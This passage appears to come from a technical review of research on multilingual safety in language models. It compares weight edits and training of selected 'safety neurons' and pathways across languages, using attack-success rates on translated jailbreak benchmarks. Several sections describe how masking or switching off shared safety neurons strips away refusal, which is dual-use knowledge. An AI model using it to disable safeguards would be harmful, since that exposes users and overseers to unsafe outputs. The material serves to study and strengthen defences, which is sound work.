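ΔW = ( XᵀX + γ X₀ᵀX₀ + λI )⁻¹ XᵀD

Here, I is the identity matrix. A singular value decomposition of a rescaled version of this solution gives the best rank-r edit. The formula is an approximation because it ignores the nonlinear function that an MLP applies to its neurons' weighted sums.

Suppose a single neuron has weights (1, 0). A harmful Bengali prompt gives it the input (1, 1) and a harmless prompt gives it (1, 0), so its response to both is 1. Its response to the English version of the harmful prompt is 3, a gap of 2. With γ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the solution is ΔW = (0.02, 1.80). This raises the response to the Bengali prompt from 1 to 2.82 and the response to the harmless prompt by only 0.02. Without the harmless-prompt penalty, the response to the harmless prompt would rise by 0.95.

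The edit can separate two prompts only if the model's activations already separate them, so the result is much worse if the harmless prompt closely resembles the harmful one. If the harmless prompt's input were (1, 0.9), the best edit would raise the harmful response by only 0.28 and the harmless response by 0.18.

### Results of the edit in eight languages

Liang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. They translated the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, an English test set, and used Qwen3Guard as the judge. The table gives average ASR in percent across the eight languages, calculated from the paper's counts of unsafe answers. The last column gives ASR in Bengali before and after the edit.

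| Model | Original | Edit | MPO | MPO and edit | Bengali, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 57.2 → 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 35.1 → 20.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 66.5 → 55.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 59.7 → 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 58.1 → 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 50.2 → 35.8 |
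| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 31.3 → 19.2 |

The edit lowered average ASR in every model. Liang and colleagues report particularly large gains in low-resource languages, but across all seven models, harmful answers fell by 24% in Bengali, compared with 47% in the other seven languages combined. In Hebrew, harmful answers rose from 109 to 115 on one Llama model and from 39 to 46 on the other.

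MPO, which trains on text, had a lower average ASR than the edit on all five Qwen models and a higher one on both Llama models. Combining the two gave the lowest average on all seven models, so adding the edit to text-based training helps. But MPO was the only outside baseline, and without an SFT or DPO run on the same prompts, it's unclear whether matching activations works better than training on text.

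Liang and colleagues call the test zero-shot because its prompts differed from the ones used to make the edit. But they had translated those harmful and harmless "anchor" prompts into all eight test languages, so the results don't show whether the edit works in held-out languages. They say the method needs only a few anchor prompts, but don't give the number. The method also needs no written refusals in the target language, which is an advantage where good ones are scarce.

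The edit barely reduced general ability in most models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 32.0% to 31.6% on multilingual school mathematics and from 49.4% to 49.2% on a multilingual MMLU. The largest MMLU loss was 2.3 points, for Qwen2.5-3B. But on Llama-3.2-1B, leaving out one of the two parts of the anchor data cut the mathematics score from 18.4% to 11.0%, and leaving out the other raised ASR to 69%, compared with 28% for the original model.

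The exact choice of neurons and the rank limit mattered less. Selecting neurons with a different method lowered the same model's ASR from 17.5% to 14.9%, and any rank from 4 to 512 gave an ASR between those two values. The team did not measure how often the edited models refused harmless prompts. They also did not report how many of the safe answers were refusals rather than garbled text, which small models probably produce often in Bengali.

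*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, also edits weights directly. It first finds the attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that matter most for ordinary tasks in each language, such as naming antonyms or capital cities. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracts the resulting weight change from those heads, which alters about 3% of the parameters. The paper reports that ASR on MultiJail fell by 40–60% in high-resource languages but only 15–30% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Like sparse weight editing, Soteria helped least in the languages where models were weakest.

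### Tracing a refusal pathway

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for neurons that support refusal in several languages. Within the attention weights, they selected neurons that ranked in the top 3% of their layer for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. They called those found in both English and another language "shared safety neurons". Switching these off raised Qwen3-8B's average non-English ASR on MultiJail from 22.1% to 34.0%, while switching off random neurons raised it only to 23.1%.

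Miao and colleagues extended this approach from single neurons to connections between layers, this time in the MLPs. They used 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 harmless prompts with ordinary answers in each language. First, they scored each neuron by how much it contributes to the answer and again kept those that rank highly only for harmful prompts. They then connected two neurons in adjacent layers if either of two tests linked them:

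- The two neurons tend to be active on the same harmful prompts, and this association is stronger than on harmless prompts.
- Setting the earlier neuron to its average value on harmless prompts changes the later neuron more than the same change to random neurons does.

The connected neurons form the language's safety pathway, and the part that also appears in the English pathway is the shared pathway. To test whether these pathways cause refusal, Miao and colleagues masked them by setting each neuron to its average value on harmless prompts. The table gives the average ASR, in percent, for languages other than English. AdvBench-x is a translated version of AdvBench.

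| Model and test | No masking | Random pathway | Shared pathway | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 | 77.4 |

The random column comes from the test of the shared pathway. Masking the shared part removed much of the remaining refusal, especially in Qwen. This is good causal evidence that refusal in other languages depends partly on neurons that English also uses. Surprisingly, masking only the shared part of Qwen's pathway weakened safety more than masking the whole pathway, possibly because the rest of the pathway also helps the model write a usable harmful answer.

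Miao and colleagues also compared the pathway with other safety neurons that had similar importance scores and activity. On Qwen3-8B, masking the pathway raised ASR on AdvBench-x by 61.1 points, while masking the matched neurons raised it by 9.3. Considering the connections between neurons therefore helps identify the ones that matter, even among neurons with similar individual scores.

As with removing a refusal direction, masking can't show whether training the same neurons would produce new refusals.

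### Training the English pathway on translated refusals

Miao and colleagues train the entire English pathway, not just the shared part, because they consider the shared part too small to contain the full refusal mechanism. This changes 0.46% to 0.71% of the parameters and leaves the rest frozen. They train on harmful English prompts with safe answers, and on translations of both into the target languages. They use the SFT loss, so activations affect only which weights the training can change.

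They also analyse how one small training step changes the loss in a target language:

change in target-language loss ≈ −η ( gₑ · gₜ + α ‖gₜ‖² )

Here gₑ and gₜ are the gradients of the English and target-language losses on the shared weights, η is the step size and α is the weight given to target-language data. Suppose gₑ = (2, 1), gₜ = (1, −1) and α = 1. Then gₑ · gₜ is 1 and ‖gₜ‖² is 2, so two-thirds of the improvement comes directly from the target-language data. For a held-out language, α is zero, and training in English helps only if gₑ · gₜ is positive, which overlapping pathways alone don't guarantee.

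The main comparison covers Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. The table gives average ASR in percent for the pathway method, Zhang and colleagues' neuron method and the most relevant of the ten text-based baselines.

| Training | Gemma, AdvBench-x | Gemma, MultiJail | Llama, AdvBench-x | Llama, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 12.3 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
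| SFT | 2.9 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 25.0 |
| DPO | 2.9 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| ORPO | 3.0 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Safety neurons | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Safety pathway | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The pathway method has the lowest average in all four columns, but the comparison with text-based training is probably unfair. Miao and colleagues seem to have reused results that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, since the Llama results on MultiJail in Bengali and Swahili match for no training, SFT, DPO and MPO. Zhao and colleagues trained on only 100 preference pairs per language and used a strict judge. Miao and colleagues do not give the size of their own training set, but Zhang and colleagues trained their neurons on 802 prompts and refusals per language.

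The pathway method's lead over the neuron method on Llama is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR of 6.03% in Bengali on MultiJail, but the later paper lists it as 10.03%. The English, Chinese and Korean figures match in both papers, so this looks like a copying error. With the original figure, the neuron method's average would be 4.5%, slightly below the pathway method's 4.6%.

### Comparison with full fine-tuning

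Because the pathway method uses refusals in the target languages, it should be compared with training all the weights on the same text. Miao and colleagues report this full fine-tuning, as well as LoRA and a run that trained random pathways of the same size. The table gives average ASR in percent on MultiJail, over more languages than in the main comparison.

| Model | None | Random pathways | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Safety pathway |
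|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

The pathway method beat every alternative by a large margin only on Qwen. On Gemma, LoRA did as well. On Llama, even random pathways achieved about 85% of the reduction, so most of the gain came from the refusal text. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also did slightly better than the pathway method on Llama in AdvBench-x (0.7% each, compared with 0.9%).

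The training settings also differed. Full fine-tuning and LoRA ran for five passes through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the pathway method ran for three at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Miao and colleagues do not explicitly state that all the runs used the same data. Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and got an ASR of 9.3% on MultiJail, close to the 8.8% they got by training selected neurons. The two papers tested different languages, but the pathway method's large advantage on Qwen may come more from poor settings for full fine-tuning than from the choice of weights.

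There is better evidence that training only a small share of the weights protects general ability. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 85.0% to 79.7%, while training selected neurons lowered it only to 84.1%. Full fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score from 79.0% to 12.9%, well below chance. That run evidently broke the model, so its ASR is not a useful baseline.

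Miao and colleagues also measured refusal of harmless prompts, which few of the other multilingual experiments did. On XSTest, the refusal rate fell from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama and from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. XSTest is in English, so these results don't rule out needless refusals in Swahili. On a multilingual version of MMLU, an easier test, refusals stayed below 1%.

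The safety scores are least reliable in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, where transfer matters most. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with Llama-Guard-3 on 97% of English answers but only 67% of Bengali and 65% of Swahili ones. Miao and colleagues report that the pathway method improved safety according to both models, but small differences between methods in these languages are weak evidence that one is safer than another.

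### Leaving out the target language

Selecting weights that English shares with other languages does not reliably make English-only training transfer to those languages. In Miao and colleagues' tests, training the selected weights in English alone lowered Gemma's average ASR on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, but left Qwen's at 23.4%, compared with 8.3% when the training included other languages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, English-only training lowered Llama's average from 31.5% to 11.0%, but raised Qwen's from 19.9% to 21.7% and Gemma's from 10.9% to 23.5%.

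Training on several languages worked better. Miao and colleagues retrained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali). Average ASR on MultiJail in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Afrikaans improved by the fewest percentage points, but it started at only 4.4%. Bengali still had the highest ASR after training, at 7.3%. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of Llama's training, ASR in Bengali fell from 66% to 13% on MultiJail and from 73% to 15% on AdvBench-x. Including Bengali lowered it to 6% on MultiJail and 0.6% on AdvBench-x.

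These gains in held-out languages are real, but Neuwinger and colleagues got similar transfer by training on refusal text in many languages. No experiment compares pathway or neuron training with full fine-tuning or LoRA on the same text with the same language held out, so the gains could come entirely from the multilingual refusals rather than from the choice of weights to train.
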